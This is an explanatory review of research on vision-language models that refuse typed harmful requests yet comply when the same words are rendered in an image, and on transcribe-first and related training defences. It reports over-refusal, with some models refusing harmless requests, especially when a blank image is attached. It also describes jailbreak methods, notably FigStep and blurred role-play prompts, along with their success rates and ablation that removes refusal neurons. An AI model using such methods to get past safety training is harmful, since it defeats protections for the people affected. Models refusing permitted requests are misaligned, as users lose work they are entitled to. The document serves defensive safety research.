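# Training vision-language models to transcribe embedded text before judging a request

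## How written requests in images get past refusal training

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. People use these models to answer questions about photographs, summarise scanned documents and work from screenshots, which often requires reading words in an image. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, but models that refuse a typed request have sometimes complied when the same words appeared in an image.

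One proposed remedy is transcribe-first training, which teaches a model to write out the words in an image, judge whether they are safe, and only then respond. The hope is that once the words exist as text, the refusals the model learned on text will apply to them. The argument is based on comparing a typed request, which reaches the model as ordinary text, with a rendered request, which is the same request drawn as words inside an image.

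### How an image becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each token and uses the sequence of embeddings to predict the next token. An image has no tokens to look up, so the model needs another way to turn it into embeddings.

Most current vision-language models process images with three parts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical set: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a small network that converts those vectors to the size the language model expects, and the language model itself. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic for Google's Gemma 3. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels square, with 64 on each side and 4,096 in all. The encoder produces a vector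 for each patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to form a 16 by 16 grid, and the resulting 256 vectors, called visual tokens, go into the prompt with the text tokens.

The language model then handles visual and text embeddings in the same way. In Qwen2.5-VL, the visual embeddings join the text embeddings in one sequence (Singh, He and Linzen, *A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The number of visual tokens varies considerably between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives limits from 70 to 1,120 per image, depending on the setting. It also describes an exception to the three-part design, a 12-billion-parameter model that has no separate vision encoder and feeds patches of raw pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication.

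The text token for "password" is the same vocabulary entry every time someone types it. A Gemma 3 visual token instead summarises a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which might hold half a letter or several small words, and it changes with the font, the size of the lettering and where the word falls on the grid. Models read such images well because developers train them to. The Qwen Team assembled 30 million samples for optical character recognition (OCR), the task of turning pictures of writing into text, and then synthesised roughly 30 million more in other languages. That training rewards reading the words correctly but doesn't teach the model which words should lead to a refusal.

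### Why a refusal learned on typed text may not carry over

Developers mostly teach refusal after a model has learned language, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests and the responses they want, including refusals, and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Many recent models, including Gemma 4, can write a reasoning trace, which is working text before the final answer. A transcript of the text in an image could go in that trace or in the visible reply.

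Developers of many vision-language models safety-trained the language model before attaching a vision encoder. Later training on images taught the combined model what pictures contain, but refusals carried over only to the extent that visual tokens triggered the same internal mechanisms as text, which they sometimes do. Studies of the models' internals provide the evidence on how often this happens and what goes wrong when it doesn't.

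Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for individual neurons that drive refusal. For harmful text they found between 48 and 130 in each model, less than 0.01% of the total on average. Silencing them cut refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average. For harmful images the same search found between zero and nine neurons, and silencing those had no consistent effect. So refusal in these models depends largely on a small set of neurons tuned to text. Most of the images in that search were photographs, however. Under a neutral typed question, all ten models refused harmful text rendered as an image more often than harmful pictures. The researchers think the models decode the words and so partly reactivate the text mechanism. Transcribe-first training would try to make roughly this process reliable.

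Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that, in the failures that remain, the model recognizes the harm but still doesn't refuse. The competing account is that the image impairs the model's ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. In three older open models, they found that harmless requests, refused requests and harmful requests that got an answer formed three separable groups in the model's internal representations. Many of the harmful answers also included warnings about risk or illegality. But their main tests kept the harmful request as typed text and added an image beside it, so the results apply more directly to the effect of an extra image than to requests written inside the image.

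Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, reach a compatible conclusion by intervening on the model. Splitting a harmful request between text and image, instead of typing all of it, lowered refusals by about 32 points on average across four open models, by 26 points on GPT-5.4-mini and by 22 on Gemini-3-Flash. When they shifted the internal representation of an image input across the boundary that separates refusals from answers on text, the models began to refuse, even when the request was harmless. The models could therefore still refuse image inputs, but their representations of most harmful ones fell on the answering side of that boundary. In a related but only correlational result, *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models whose image and text embeddings lie further apart give unsafe responses more often.

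Some of the problem has little to do with safety. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary test questions both as typed text and as images of text. On grade-school mathematics, the open model InternVL3-8B fell from 78% correct with typed questions to 43% with images, while GPT-5.2 scored about 96% on both. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to models writing much shorter answers and skipping the working when given images. If refusing also depends on working through the request, skipping that step could weaken refusals too, though the experiments did not test this.

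### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) was an early and simple demonstration that written requests in images can get past refusal training. Earlier attacks on vision-language models had mostly relied on computing small changes to an image's pixels, which usually required access to the model's internals. FigStep required only sending the model a picture and a line of text. The picture contained the harmful phrase in plain lettering, and the typed prompt was a harmless instruction to complete what was started in the picture, so a check of the typed words alone would not detect the harmful request.

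Researchers usually measure such an attack by its success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. In the published version of the FigStep paper, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) used 500 harmful questions on ten topics and judged the responses by hand. FigStep's success rate averaged 82.5% across six open models of that time, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed in directly. They tried each question five times and counted a success if any try worked, so these rates are higher than single-try rates would be.

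The average combines very different results. A MiniGPT-4 model built on Llama 2, which had strong safety training for its day, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. Another, built on Vicuna-13B, went only from 83.4% to 85.2% because it already answered most harmful questions when someone typed them.

A smaller test by the same team suggests that drawing words in an image was not enough to defeat these models. Using 50 questions and three models, the team drew each original question in an image and typed an instruction to answer it. This succeeded 0%, 26% and 4% of the time, against 92%, 90% and 82% for the full FigStep method. Typing out all the text in FigStep, with no image, succeeded 60%, 30% and 0% of the time. The attack needed both the image and the wording, so the headline comparison with typed questions overstates the effect of rendering alone.

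FigStep differs from prompt injection, another attack that often uses text in images. In a prompt injection, a third party plants a command in a document or picture, and the model follows it against the user's wishes. In FigStep, the user wants the harmful answer and uses both the typed prompt and the picture to get it.

### Measuring the difference

To ask whether a model treats the two forms alike, one gives it the same *N* harmful requests twice, typed and then rendered, and subtracts one refusal rate from the other:

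$$\text{refusal gap} = \frac{\text{typed requests refused}}{N} - \frac{\text{rendered requests refused}}{N}$$

A model that refuses 90 of 100 typed requests and 70 of the same requests rendered as images has a refusal gap of 20 percentage points. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also subtract the image result from the text result in *TokenSwap*, where they measure accuracy on ordinary questions. They replaced some of the words in each question with images and found that accuracy fell much less with pictures of the words themselves than with pictures of the objects the words stood for.

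The aim is modality-invariant refusal, meaning that whether the model refuses depends on what someone asks, not on how the request is presented (typed or rendered as an image). This requires a gap of zero between the refusal rates for typed and rendered requests, but a zero gap isn't enough to show that refusal is modality-invariant. The Vicuna-based model above would probably show a small gap because it refused little in either form. The two rates can also match while the model refuses different requests in each form.

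An attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. CogVLM, one of the six FigStep models, fulfilled only 8.2% of the typed questions, largely because it kept replying that the image contained no information, when there was no image. A model that misreads the lettering in an image can fail in the same harmless way.

Models can also over-refuse, meaning they refuse harmless requests. A model that refused every image containing text would block all harmful requests written in images, but it would be useless for reading documents. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests for over-refusal by using the same typed prompt with images of harmful instructions and images of harmless ones, such as how to make a cake.

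Rendering a request as an image changes two things at once, because it moves the words out of the typed prompt and adds an image. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding an image by leaving the request typed and attaching a blank picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused 63% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 12%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The blank picture also lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 points. Wei and colleagues report the opposite in an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where a blank image raised attack success by 28%. The difference in refusal rates between typed and rendered requests can therefore be smaller or larger than the effect of moving the words, so a careful test would include a typed request with a blank image attached.

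### One request by three routes

Suppose someone wants help reading a partner's private messages without the partner knowing, and writes this as a single sentence.

When the request is typed, the model receives perhaps fifteen text tokens. They include the words for "private messages" and "without", in much the same order as in many requests its developers used in refusal training. The model writes a short refusal, perhaps suggesting that the user talk to the partner.

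In the rendered route, the same sentence appears in black letters on a white square, and the user types only a request to answer the question in the picture. Gemma 3 would receive this as 256 visual tokens and about ten text tokens. The text tokens are harmless, and the harmful content is spread across the visual tokens that cover the lettering. Unless those tokens trigger the same refusal as before, the model starts to explain how to get into the phone.

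The third route begins with the same picture, but the model first transcribes the words it reads in the image. It then writes a judgement, for example that the request is for covert access to another person's messages, and refuses. By the time it writes the judgement, the request is present as the same text tokens that the typed sentence would have used.

How closely transcription matches a typed request depends on whether it takes one pass or two. Sun and colleagues draw this distinction, though they prompted models to transcribe ordinary questions and did not train them to do it. In two-pass transcription, one call extracts the text and a second call receives it as a new text prompt, so the second call looks almost exactly like a typed request. In one-pass transcription, the model reads and answers in a single output, so the visual tokens are still in the context and the harmful sentence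 is in the model's own output. Refusal training deals mainly with sentences that come from a user, so whether learned refusals cover the one-pass case equally well needs to be tested.

The copy also has to be faithful. A caption describes an image and may not include its words verbatim. "A note with a question about phone messages" would be a fair caption for this picture, but a judge with only that caption would have no reason to refuse. A transcript that left out the words about the partner not knowing would fail in the same way.

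### Three positions

The first approach is to transcribe the text before judging the request. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) do this by prompting alone, telling the model to transcribe the image, assess the content and then respond. In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a model to write a caption before its answer, which is a looser requirement than a verbatim transcript.

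Others would train the model to refuse directly, without transcribing the text first. *MMAligner* does this by training the model so that harmful image inputs fall inside the boundary where it already refuses. The case for this approach is strongest if Wei and colleagues are right that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it, because a transcript would then add no information the model lacks.

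The remaining option is to use separate components, one to turn the image into text and another to decide whether the request is acceptable. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier method of this general kind, ECSO, which does not change the model's training. It checks the model's answer and, if it looks unsafe, replaces the image with a written description and has the model respond again from text only. The intermediate text can be inspected and filtered, although FigStep got past early filters that relied on OCR.

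## The case for reading the text out before judging it

The argument for transcribing first is that vision-language models usually judge safety best on text. Developers have done most of their refusal training on typed requests. Repeating that work for images would mean covering the same requests in every font, layout and image quality a user might choose. Transcribing an image turns the request back into text, which the existing training covers.

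Transcription also changes how the model processes the words. A language model is a stack of layers, and each token passes through them from first to last. If the model recognizes a word in an image only at a middle layer, the earlier layers have already processed the image without that information. Once the model writes the word down, the word enters the first layer as a text token, and every layer can use it.

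Research on factual questions suggests that this delay matters, at least in some models. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of things such as a glacier and asked questions such as which country it was in. Even when they identified the thing correctly, 11 of 14 models recalled fewer facts from the picture than from a question that named it. In three models with large losses, the identity of the pictured thing became clear only in the middle to late layers, after the early layers that the language model uses to look up facts. Copying the output of those early layers from the text-only model recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when the researchers copied it to random positions.

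Prompting the models to reason in writing before answering often helped too. Pixtral-12B rose from 36% to 48% correct, although LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, had much more training on images, identified the pictured thing early, and lost little or no accuracy. The case for transcription is therefore weaker for models that turn images into text-like representations early.

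### Splitting one step into three

Song and colleagues express the idea as a change in what each part of the output depends on. Normally the model goes straight from an image *I* and a typed instruction *p* to a response *R*:

$$P(R \mid I, p)$$

This is the probability of a response given the image and the instruction. The model has to read the words, judge them and answer in a single step, and nothing forces it to finish judging before it starts to answer. Transcribing first adds a transcript *T* and a safety judgement *S*:

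$$P(R, S, T \mid I) = P(T \mid I) \times P(S \mid T) \times P(R \mid S, T)$$

The model now transcribes the text in the image, judges the transcript, and bases its response on the transcript and the judgement. It uses the image only for transcription, so a strange font or a blurred picture can affect the judgement only by changing the transcript.

Mistakes in the early steps carry through to the later ones. Suppose a model copies the harmful part of a request correctly 95% of the time, and recognises the harm in 95% of those correct copies. It would catch about 90% of harmful requests this way (0.95 × 0.95), plus any it recognised from a faulty copy.

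The equation also assumes that, given the transcript, the judgement does not depend on the image. By the ordinary rules of probability, the second term should be *P*(*S* | *T*, *I*), because the judgement could depend on both. Two-pass transcription removes the dependence on the image, but Song and colleagues ask for all three parts in one pass, so the image stays in the model's context.

A blank picture can change what a model refuses, even when the model is told to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues told models that the blank picture was a meaningless placeholder and asked them to disregard it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused 52% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, down from 64% without the instruction. In three open models, the blank picture did not raise such refusals even without the instruction, so one-pass transcription may come close to satisfying the equation in some models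 and not in others.

### The neurons behind refusal

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from inside the models that safety judgement works best on text. They searched for safety neurons and found an average of about 88 per model for harmful text, but very few for harmful images.

They first gave each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered. They then looked for neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two groups, which narrowed roughly a million neurons to about 2,000 candidates per model.

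A difference in activity doesn't show that a neuron causes refusals, since the neuron might respond to the word "bomb" without influencing what the model does next. To test for influence, the researchers took harmful requests and replaced a candidate neuron's activity with its average level on harmless requests, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the model then became less likely to begin its reply with a refusal, the neuron had contributed to refusing. Disturbing almost any neuron can change the output a little, so they did the same to 300 control neurons and kept only candidates with a clearly larger effect.

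Models can also compensate when one neuron stops working, which hides other neurons with the same role. Li and colleagues therefore silenced all the neurons they had found and searched again, for a total of three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds.

The main causal test is ablation, which means silencing the whole set. Ablation reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate set of harmful questions. The models otherwise worked about as well as before. In the seven models given a standard test of general knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. This suggests that refusals did not fall simply because ablation damaged the models.

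In a test more directly relevant to the transcription argument, the researchers silenced the text neurons and showed the models harmful pictures with a neutral typed question. Refusals fell by 20 points on average. The models were relying partly on their text neurons even to refuse pictures, which suggests that they refuse a harmful image more reliably when its content reaches those neurons.

There are reasons to be cautious about the neuron counts. In some models, silencing the text neurons mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and had less effect on whether the model helped with the request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had no visual safety neurons by this measure, but it refused so few of the harmful images that there was little refusal to trace. The search also targets individual neurons, so it would miss a mechanism spread thinly across many.

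Li and colleagues tried to address the last problem by studying directions instead of neurons. A direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and removing one erases that pattern from the model's internal representation. They report that about five directions capture text safety, while capturing visual safety takes at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 53.

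These figures support the claim less well than the headline numbers suggest. The effect of removing text directions levels off early, but in most of the models refusals have fallen by only a few points by then, so the five directions account for only a small part of text refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing a single visual direction lowered refusals by 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with visual safety being spread evenly over 50 directions. The neuron ablations are stronger evidence that refusal depends mainly on text.

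*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at the level of whole layers. The layers that best separated harmful from harmless typed requests stayed largely inactive when the harm was in a picture. When the researchers added a small set of trained input vectors, without changing the model itself, those layers became active for harmful pictures too. The pictures showed things such as guns and injuries, so the result is only indirect evidence about requests written in an image.

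That experiment also shows that a transcript isn't the only way to reach the text mechanism. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained models to unlearn harmful answers using text alone, and attack success fell below 8% for both typed attacks and attacks that included images. Safety training on text can therefore carry over to images without transcription. Li and colleagues conclude from the neuron study that developers will probably need to train safety directly on visual representations. The argument for transcribing is that it requires less of the model, because the text mechanism receives text and doesn't have to respond to visual tokens.

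### Text that is degraded but still legible

Song and colleagues tested what happens when a request is harder to read. They merged harmful requests from three benchmarks, removed duplicates and rewrote the rest with a role-play template, which gave them 770 prompts. The template presents the model as an expert who needs a description of the harmful activity to teach people how to prevent it. They drew each prompt as an image at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), which made 6,930 images for each model. The only text they typed was an instruction to answer the questions in the picture. Three language models judged the responses, and people settled the 4% of cases where the three disagreed.

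At 15 DPI the models could read almost nothing, so the attacks failed. At 300 DPI they read nearly every character. Attack success usually peaked between these two resolutions, where the text was blurry but the models could still read most of it. The table gives the results for six of the ten models that Song and colleagues tested.

| Model | Attack success, typed | Highest attack success, rendered | Characters read correctly at that resolution | Attack success at 300 DPI |
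|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 42.9% (60 DPI) | 92% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% (60 DPI) | 85% | 2.1% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% (60 DPI) | 78% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 67.4% (45 DPI) | 92% | 35.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% (90 DPI) | 97% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% (150 DPI) | 99.5% | 48.1% |

The clearest support for transcribing first comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fulfilled none of the 770 prompts as plain text but 43% of them as images at 60 DPI, even though it could transcribe 92% of the characters when asked. This suggests that transcribing the prompts first could help it judge them more reliably.

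GPT-4.1 and Doubao fulfilled fewer requests from sharp images than from typed text, so putting words in an image doesn't always weaken a model's safety. But GLM-4.5V fulfilled 58% of the prompts at 300 DPI, twice its rate for typed text. It read almost every character at that resolution, so difficulty in reading can't explain the increase.

Song and colleagues propose that deciphering degraded text uses up processing that the model would otherwise spend on judging safety. They call this cognitive overload. To look for signs of it, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the model's internal activity at each layer to tell harmful from harmless text. They trained the probes on 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed examples, then applied them unchanged to images. The probes detected harm in the early layers when the images were sharp, but only in deeper layers when they were degraded.

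The delay fits the argument for transcribing the text first, because a transcript would give the early layers clean text to process. But a probe shows only when information about harm becomes detectable, not whether the delay causes the model to comply. Song and colleagues did not test this by changing the model's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with neurons.

The team ruled out the simpler explanation that low-resolution images raise attack success because they produce fewer visual tokens, which gives the model less to process. When they added blank padding to the degraded images to produce about as many tokens as the sharp ones, attack success on Qwen3-VL-235B stayed high, at 69%. Blurring the sharp images also raised attack success considerably, while noise, distortion and covering parts of the text raised it less.

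Results on ordinary tasks suggest that overload, if it occurs, is mainly a problem with degraded text. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, gave models up to 48 invented facts on a page, either as text or as a clear image of the text, and the models retrieved them equally well from both. They did worse only when the images were deliberately blurred. But a model that can read an image may not treat it like text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), models could transcribe rendered passages almost completely, yet they used the information differently depending on whether it came as an image or as text.

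### Asking for a transcript and a safety check

Song and colleagues then tested a defence based on the three-step equation. Their prompt tells the model to copy the text exactly, including any errors, and then to analyse whether it contains harmful instructions and whether its final question is harmful. The model is told to refuse if either is harmful. For Qwen3-VL-235B, attack success on degraded images fell from about 67% to 4%, and the peak at middle resolutions disappeared in the other tested models. The prompt caused no refusals on a set of harmless document questions, though it made the outputs longer.

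This is a large effect for a change that requires no training, but it has several limits as evidence for transcribe-first training. Most obviously, the researchers only prompted the models. The result shows that these models can carry out the three steps when told to, but it gives little evidence about whether training would make them do so by default or keep doing so when a user asks them to skip the transcript.

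Most of the high attack rates also depend on the role-play template. Without it, Qwen3-VL-235B fulfilled none of the typed requests, 3% of those in sharp images and 12% of those in degraded ones. Doubao's figures were 0%, 3.5% and 9%. Degrading the text still made attacks more successful, but most requests without the template failed at every resolution. Some of the defence's success may come from the instruction to check the final question, because the template works by surrounding that question with a respectable reason for asking it.

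The experiments also don't show which part of the prompt reduced the attacks. Song and colleagues did not test a prompt that asked for a transcript without a safety check, or the reverse. Their other comparisons changed the image, the template or the number of tokens.

The safety check, which told Qwen3-VL-235B to look for harm and refuse, probably caused much of the drop in attack success. If the transcript had helped only by giving the model the same words as text, attack success should have fallen to around 31%, its rate when the researchers typed the same prompts, but it fell to 4%. The researchers did not report results for typed prompts with the same safety check, which would have shown how much of the drop it caused.

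An earlier attempt to warn models about text in images was much less successful. Gong and colleagues added a system prompt telling models to check first whether an image contained text, but FigStep attacks still succeeded between 48% and 68% of the time. The models were also older and weaker, so it is hard to know whether the lack of a transcript explains the worse result.

In *SIA*, Na, Jeong and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating reading from judging, although they used captions instead of verbatim transcripts. They prompted models to describe an image, infer the user's intent, and then answer. Their main test paired images and typed questions that looked harmless separately but together suggested something harmful, such as a picture of a painting in a gallery and a question about which brush to use to add to the painting.

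Adding a caption to the image and question raised the share of safe responses by 10 to 20 points in the three models tested. LLaVA-1.6-7B went from 19% to 37%, and Gemma 3 4B from 28% to 49%. Describing the image therefore helped even without an explicit judgement. Adding that judgement, in the form of the inferred intent, raised the share by another 14 or 15 points in each model. The full method's final-answer prompt also includes an instruction to reply safely and responsibly, which may account for some of the gain.

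Na and colleagues also tried removing the image once the model had the caption and the inferred intent. Two models became 2 or 3 points safer, while LLaVA became 5 points less safe. This suggests that removing the image matters much less than adding the caption and inferred intent. But a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture, so LLaVA might have lost useful information that a full transcript of a written request would keep.

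### Why a prompt may not be enough

A developer could put the three-step instruction in every system prompt instead of training the model to follow it. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, Claude 4.5 and Qwen3-VL always followed it in their tests, so the case for training depends on whether compliance is as reliable with other models and on other tasks.

Many models did badly on ordinary questions when a single prompt told them to transcribe the text and then answer. When Sun and colleagues had models transcribe grade-school mathematics problems before solving them, InternVL3-8B scored 0% in one pass and 88% in two, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 0% and 96%. These models could read the problems and solve them, but could not reliably do both in response to one prompt. GPT-5.2 was an exception, scoring 78% in one pass and 68% in two, both well below its score from the image alone.

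Li and Shi found a related problem when they asked models to review long recordings and documents. When one prompt asked for a transcript followed by a review, the models often cut the review short, and sometimes the transcript filled the entire output. Requesting the transcript and the review in separate calls gave better results. Giving the model much more room to reason before a direct review did not help, because it used that room to plan instead of writing out the source.

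A harmful request is usually a few sentences long, so a model is unlikely to reach its output limit before judging it. The risk is greater when the request sits inside a long scanned document, where a model could use most of its output copying harmless pages. Transcribing in one call and judging in another would avoid this, but a developer would have to run the model twice for each image. Training can keep everything in one output by rewarding the model only when it finishes the transcript, judges the request and acts on that judgement.

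## How models are trained to describe or transcribe first

Training can work better than prompting, at least for safety reasoning. Gou, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried both in *SURE*, using two open models that already reasoned in writing. They prompted the models to analyse the image and the typed text, reconstruct the user's real request, and assess its risk before answering. For training, they used written examples of similar analysis.

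| Model | Measure | No defence | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulberry-LLaVA | Attacks that succeeded | 79% | 48% | 9% |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | Harmless requests refused | 17% | 28% | 6% |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | Attacks that succeeded | 39% | 33% | 3% |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | Harmless requests refused | 10% | 18% | 11% |

A third of the attacks used FigStep's layout, with the harmful request written in the image. The prompt made both models refuse more harmless requests, which training mostly avoided. With the prompt, an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, sometimes concluded correctly that a request was harmless but then apologised and refused anyway. Training therefore has to teach a model both to judge a request and to act on that judgement.

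These examples taught safety analysis and did not require the model to copy the words in the image. The other five methods in this section train models to write captions or reasoning and also do not require this copying. These methods show how developers could build transcribe-first training, but they are only indirect evidence of how well it would work.

### A training example and its harmless twin

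The illustrative pair below has the fields that transcribe-first training would need.

| Field | Harmful request | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Image | "How do I read my partner's private messages without them knowing?" | "How do I stop my partner reading my private messages without me knowing?" |
| Typed prompt | Answer the question in the image. | Answer the question in the image. |
| Transcript | The sentence in the image, word for word | The sentence in the image, word for word |
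| Verdict | Unsafe: asks for covert access to another person's messages | Safe: asks how to protect the user's own messages |
| Response | Declines and suggests talking to the partner | Explains how to change a passcode and sign out other devices |

The typed prompts are identical and the images share most of their alarming words, so a model that had learned to refuse any image mentioning "private messages" would wrongly refuse the twin.

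Developers can train on such examples by imitation or by reward. Imitation means supervised fine-tuning, here with a target text *y* made up of the transcript, the verdict and the response, in that order. Given an image *I* and a typed prompt *p*, training raises the probability of each token of the target by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid I, p, y_{<t})$$

where *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the target that comes before token *t*. Every token has the same weight, so a long transcript adds far more terms to this sum than a one-word verdict does. The model also learns the verdict from a perfect transcript, because the text before it comes from the written example. In use, the model has to judge its own transcript, including any errors.

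SafeCap and SafeGRPO both reward the model through reinforcement learning, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares several of the model's outputs, called rollouts, for the same image and prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Nobody has to write an ideal output, but the developer has to define a score, and the model may learn any behaviour that raises it.

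### What the written examples contain

Gou and colleagues built SURE's training set around requests written in images. They rendered 538 harmful instructions as text on blank backgrounds and paired each image with the same typed prompt, which asked for a detailed answer with methods and steps. GPT-4o then wrote a three-part trace for each pair, first describing the image and what the user wants, then identifying the safety rules the request breaks, and finally refusing.

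The set also includes 50 harmless questions with alarming words, taken from a test called XSTest. For each, GPT-4o explained why the question looks harmful but isn't, and compared it with a harmful question of the same form. Of the six methods, this one comes closest to training on twins, although it has more than ten harmful requests for every harmless lookalike. Another 570 examples teach reasoning on ordinary image questions.

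SURE uses each example twice, once with the trace and once with only the final response, so that the model doesn't reason at length about simple questions. When Gou and colleagues trained on the final responses alone, the models resisted simple attacks better but did worse on general tasks, and DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat became more vulnerable to complex attacks than before training. The traces therefore helped, but mixing in examples without them also teaches the model that the trace is optional. That would be a problem for a method that needs a transcript every time.

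Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECOT*, tested how little a trace can contain. They trained three versions of each model on 2,030 unsafe pairs of images and typed queries and as many ordinary ones. The first version learned to give bare refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot fulfill that request." The second learned short stock explanations for each risk category that did not refer to the particular image or query. The third learned longer explanations that an 11-billion-parameter Llama model had generated from the image, the query and the risk category.

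The researchers then tested the models on neutral questions, each paired once with an image that made it safe to answer and once with an image that made it unsafe. A language model judged whether each response was a refusal.

| Training responses | Llama 3.2: unsafe refused | Llama 3.2: safe answered | Qwen2-VL: unsafe refused | Qwen2-VL: safe answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 12% | 99% | 6% | 98% |
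| Bare refusals | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99% | 8% |
| Stock explanations | 52% | 67% | 79% | 40% |
| Explanations that describe the image | 66% | 74% | 47% | 79% |

The Llama model trained on bare refusals did well on held-out examples from its own training sources, refusing every unsafe query and answering 98% of the ordinary ones, but it refused nearly everything in the new test. It may have learned to tell the two data sources apart instead of learning what makes a request harmful. Training on harmless twins would discourage that shortcut.

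Both kinds of explanation reduced the problem. Describing the image improved Llama on both measures, but it mainly made Qwen2-VL more willing to answer both safe and unsafe requests. SmolVLM, a smaller model, was slightly less accurate overall with the longer explanations than with the stock ones. Longer explanations therefore don't reliably make a model better at recognising harm.

The stock explanations would be poor examples for teaching transcription. One, which states that the image shows activities such as the improper use of hazardous equipment, could accompany any image in the "physical harm" category. A model can learn to produce such sentences without relying on the details of the image. The longer explanations depend on the image but can still leave out its words. One describes a phone displaying a text message and mentions that the screen shows the recipient's name and the message's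 contents, but does not quote the message.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of the response more cleanly in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They kept the 2,000 unsafe inputs from VLGuard, an existing safety data set, but replaced the original responses, which were mostly simple refusals. In the new responses, a larger model explained why the input was unsafe before giving a safe response.

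Training on either the original or the new responses almost eliminated successful FigStep attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B, which had succeeded 59% of the time. The model performed better on harmless inputs after training on the new responses. On a general test with several images per question, its accuracy fell from 63% to 46% with the original responses, but only to 62% with the new ones. It also handled 91% of safe situations correctly after training on the new responses, compared with 64% for the originals.

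The model seemed better at one thing when trained on the original responses, catching unsafe situations in which neither the image nor the question was harmful alone. It got 62% of these right, against 23% when trained on the new responses. Ding and colleagues attribute the higher score to indiscriminate refusal. After the original training, Qwen2-VL refused 42% of harmless instructions when they came with a blank white picture and 18% when they came with no picture.

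The same team then built a data set called MIS for risks that arise from two images together. For example, harmless pictures of a camera and a bedroom together suggest covert surveillance. The team added 500 ordinary questions to the 4,000 safety examples in the training set. A 78-billion-parameter model wrote the traces in a fixed order, first identifying what is in both images, then reasoning about the risk these things create given the typed instruction, and finally responding safely.

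Verbatim transcription would not help in that case, because the pictures contain no words. A model that has to handle both kinds of image would need to describe objects as well as transcribe text. The traces also seem to protect ordinary performance slightly. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 61.3% across five general tests after training with MIS traces, 59.9% after training with responses that began with an apology instead, and 60.5% before either.

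### SafeCap: rewarding a caption and an answer

SafeCap, which Ma and colleagues released in August 2026, prompts the model to describe the image in detail between a pair of caption tags and then answer the user. Training uses no written examples of good captions, only images and questions from SPA-VL, a public safety dataset. For each image and question, the model writes eight rollouts, each of which can earn three kinds of reward.

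The first check is for format. The output must contain exactly one complete caption block, the caption and the answer must both contain text, and the output must end before the length limit. An output that fails gets no reward for its caption or answer. Without this check, a model could earn reward for a good opening and then repeat itself until it reached the limit.

#### The answer reward

A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads the question and the answer and gives two scores from 0 to 5. The usefulness score *u* measures how well the answer meets the question's legitimate needs, and the risk score *h* measures how much harmful content it contains. The reward is

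$$R_{\text{answer}} = u \times \gamma^{h}, \qquad \gamma = 0.35$$

so each extra point of risk cuts the reward by 65%.

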